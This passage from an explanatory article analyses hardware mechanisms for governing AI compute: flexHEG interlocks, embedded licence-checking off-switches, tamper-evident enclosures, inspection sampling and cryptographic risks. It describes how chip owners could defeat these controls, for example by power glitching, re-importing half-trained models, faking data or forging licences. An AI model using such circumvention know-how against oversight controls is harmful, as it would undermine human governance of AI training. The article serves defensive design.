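An owner could also try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back in as "new" data. The interlock could require an auditor's approval for large amounts of outside data, or delay its entry. If each run were limited to 10<sup>26</sup> operations and outside data were delayed by three months, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten runs and at least 27 months of waiting.

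Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place for outside developers to build an interlock, since they could replace the card without redesigning the GPU. But NVLink traffic within an NVL72 doesn't pass through the network card, so an interlock there could miss a training run that stayed inside one system, unless the guarantee processor had another way to count the work.

The guarantee processor could read the GPU's memory directly and repeat a sample of its calculations. But a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the data, because it passes through several other components before reaching the processor. Nvidia's current protected mode also blocks such access, so Nvidia might have to change that mode.

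Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of separate circuits, but is a single point of failure. The loss of speed is unknown. An interlock on the network card would have to keep up with 800 gigabits a second, and one closer to the die would have to handle far more.

### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches take the opposite approach and spread licence checks across the die. When the chip powers on, each security block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the owner passes it to the regulator. The regulator signs the nonce, and the block raises its allowance if the signature is valid. Each operation the block controls then lowers the allowance by one, and the operations stop when it reaches zero.

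Each block can perform a very simple operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right depending on its address. If enough blocks stop, data goes to the wrong places and the chip's results become useless. Inspectors would have to check that the layout leaves no useful route around the blocks.

The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> nonces. There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any old one is about 10<sup>−25</sup>. This protection fails if someone has weakened the random number generator, as in the dopant trojan of Becker and colleagues. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead.

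The design creates two practical problems. After a power cut, every chip would need new licences to work again. Each renewal would also send out 160 kilobytes of random-looking data per chip, which could worry the operator of a disconnected data centre because stolen information might be hidden in it.

The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 gates, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. The share of an H100 that 10,000 blocks would occupy is

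(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Ansari doubts there is room for side-channel defences, based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, where such defences took up extra space. But even if the blocks were three times as large, they would occupy only 1.5% of the chip. The doubt matters most for Petrie's alternative blocks, some of which contain secret keys.

Glitching could be a bigger problem than Petrie's argument suggests, because an attacker who has to glitch thousands of separate circuits may not have to do it all at once. Suppose that each disturbance of the chip's power supply gives every block a 1% chance of accepting a false licence, and that blocks that accept one stay unlocked. After 69 disturbances, about half the blocks would be unlocked. Petrie lists detectors that reset a block's allowance after a glitch as a possible extra, but they should be a basic requirement,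 even though they would make the blocks larger.

### Has anyone built either design?

Neither design appears to have a complete public prototype. In April 2026, Ansari rated both as needing research and development, his category for plausible mechanisms without working prototypes. Companies or governments may have unpublished prototypes.

Parts of flexHEG are further along. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use in fine detail, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports similar measurements on an Nvidia H200. The paper cites a collection of 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

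Power readings are useful because an owner would struggle to fake them without altering the hardware, but they don't test whether an enclosure could prevent that alteration. The more urgent experiment is to put current accelerators in a sealed rack, run them at full power for months, and pay independent experts to break in.

### When is evidence enough?

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, much as nuclear inspectors do, because perfect protection is unrealistic. Tamper evidence makes sense when the owner wants to avoid getting caught and inspectors can visit. It would not help with a smuggled chip that no inspector will see, or with a government that has decided to break a treaty openly.

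| Purpose | Protection that may be enough |
| --- | --- |
| Checking a company's reports about past use | Existing chip security, seals and random inspections |
| Checking a rival state's reports about past use | Tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and inspectors from both sides |
| Stopping smuggled chips from running | A licence lock and a response that disables the chip |
| Guaranteeing that a state will keep to limits in future | The same, with protection that is costly to defeat on every chip |
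| Preventing theft of a single valuable key | Immediate erasure on every chip that holds such a key |

For past use, inspectors can often rely on a random sample, as they can when looking for trojans or missing GPUs. But they may overlook tampering on a chip they check. If an inspection of a tampered chip detects the problem with probability *d*, and the owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of a large stock, the chance of finding at least one case among *n* chips is

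1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>

If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips, the results are:

| Chance of spotting tampering on an affected chip | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | About 300 |
| 50% | 78% | About 600 |
| 10% | 26% | About 3,000 |

Larger samples only help if the inspectors' mistakes are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner has learned to open and close the seals perfectly, and that inspectors would otherwise notice every broken one. The chance of detection with 300 checks is then half of 95%, or about 48%, and inspecting every chip would only raise it to 50%. Two unrelated kinds of protection, such as seals and cameras, would be better than checking more of the same seals.

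The number of inspections needed also depends on how many chips the owner tampers with. If an owner had to unlock 2,000 of 10,000 chips for a training run, inspectors who detected tampering in half of the unlocked chips they checked would need 29 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. But an owner who wanted a single attestation key could open one chip, and 300 checks would have a 3% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore support a limit on large-scale computing, but protecting individual keys requires a tamper response or a register that makes one stolen key nearly useless.

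A disabling response is useful even against a state that openly breaks a treaty, if it destroys many of the chips that the state's experts practise on and delays the use of the rest. But no published test shows how long that delay would be, so a treaty should not depend on the disabling response alone.

### How soon could chips have this protection?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the circuits to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and the new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old ones obsolete for frontier AI. A manufacturer that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

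Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks realistic for new chip designs. Protection added from outside could arrive sooner. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, with usable results in one to three years. A full flexHEG project would cost $10 million to $100 million and could lead to deployment in two to four years if it were easy to fit to existing hardware. This is cheap compared with the value of the chips, so governments should pay for the enclosure work now, even if they haven't decided which rules to enforce.

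Until then, companies will keep buying unprotected chips. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued, every new chip were protected and no chips wore out, unprotected chips would provide 43% of the total computing power after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. Their share would fall only because the total grew, and they would still provide as much computing power as when the first protected chip went on sale.

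O'Gara and colleagues therefore see particular value in mechanisms that owners can add to existing chips. A treaty could require owners to register old chips and move them into sealed racks. This would not reach chips that smugglers had already hidden. Embedded off-switches can't help with those chips either, because nobody can add new circuits to a finished die.

### If the cryptography fails

The algorithms built into a chip may become insecure while the chip is still in use. In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

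The statement doesn't show that ECDSA, the signature scheme in Petrie's main design, has failed. But if someone found a way to calculate an ECDSA private key from its public key, they could write valid licences for every chip with that public key. All 10,000 blocks would accept them, because they would all use the same algorithm. The regulator also couldn't replace the public key, because it would be stored in mask ROM, which is permanent.

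Petrie suggests building several kinds of block into each chip, some of them using post-quantum algorithms. The post-quantum blocks would need to handle much more data. A common post-quantum signature is about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA, so signing 10,000 nonces separately would produce about 24 megabytes of licences per chip.

Another of Petrie's designs uses no cryptographic algorithm. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the regulator. Every month it requests 50 of them, chosen at random, and accepts the licence if they are correct. After 100 licences, someone who had recorded every answer would know at most half of the bits. Petrie estimates that forging the next licence would then take about 2<sup>25</sup> guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

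This assumes that the attacker keeps guessing the same 50 bits. An attacker who could ask for a new set after each failure would know about half of the bits in each set and have an even chance of guessing each of the others. Each attempt would succeed with probability 0.75<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. With Petrie's delays of one second for choosing the bits and one second for checking the answer, success would take about six weeks on average. Blocks that allow new sets would need longer delays or more secret bits.

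MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the NSA told owners of sensitive government systems to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust. The agency warned that these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It also advised owners to leave enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, and to plan to replace hardware when necessary.

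Post-quantum algorithms may not be a permanent solution either. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US standards. According to MeriTalk, experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today.

FlexHEG's guarantee processor could receive a new signature algorithm through a firmware update, but it would have to check that update with the old algorithm. An attacker who had already broken the old algorithm could sign their own update. Designers should therefore require every update, from the start, to carry two signatures based on different kinds of mathematics. If one algorithm failed, the other could still protect the update that replaced the failed one.
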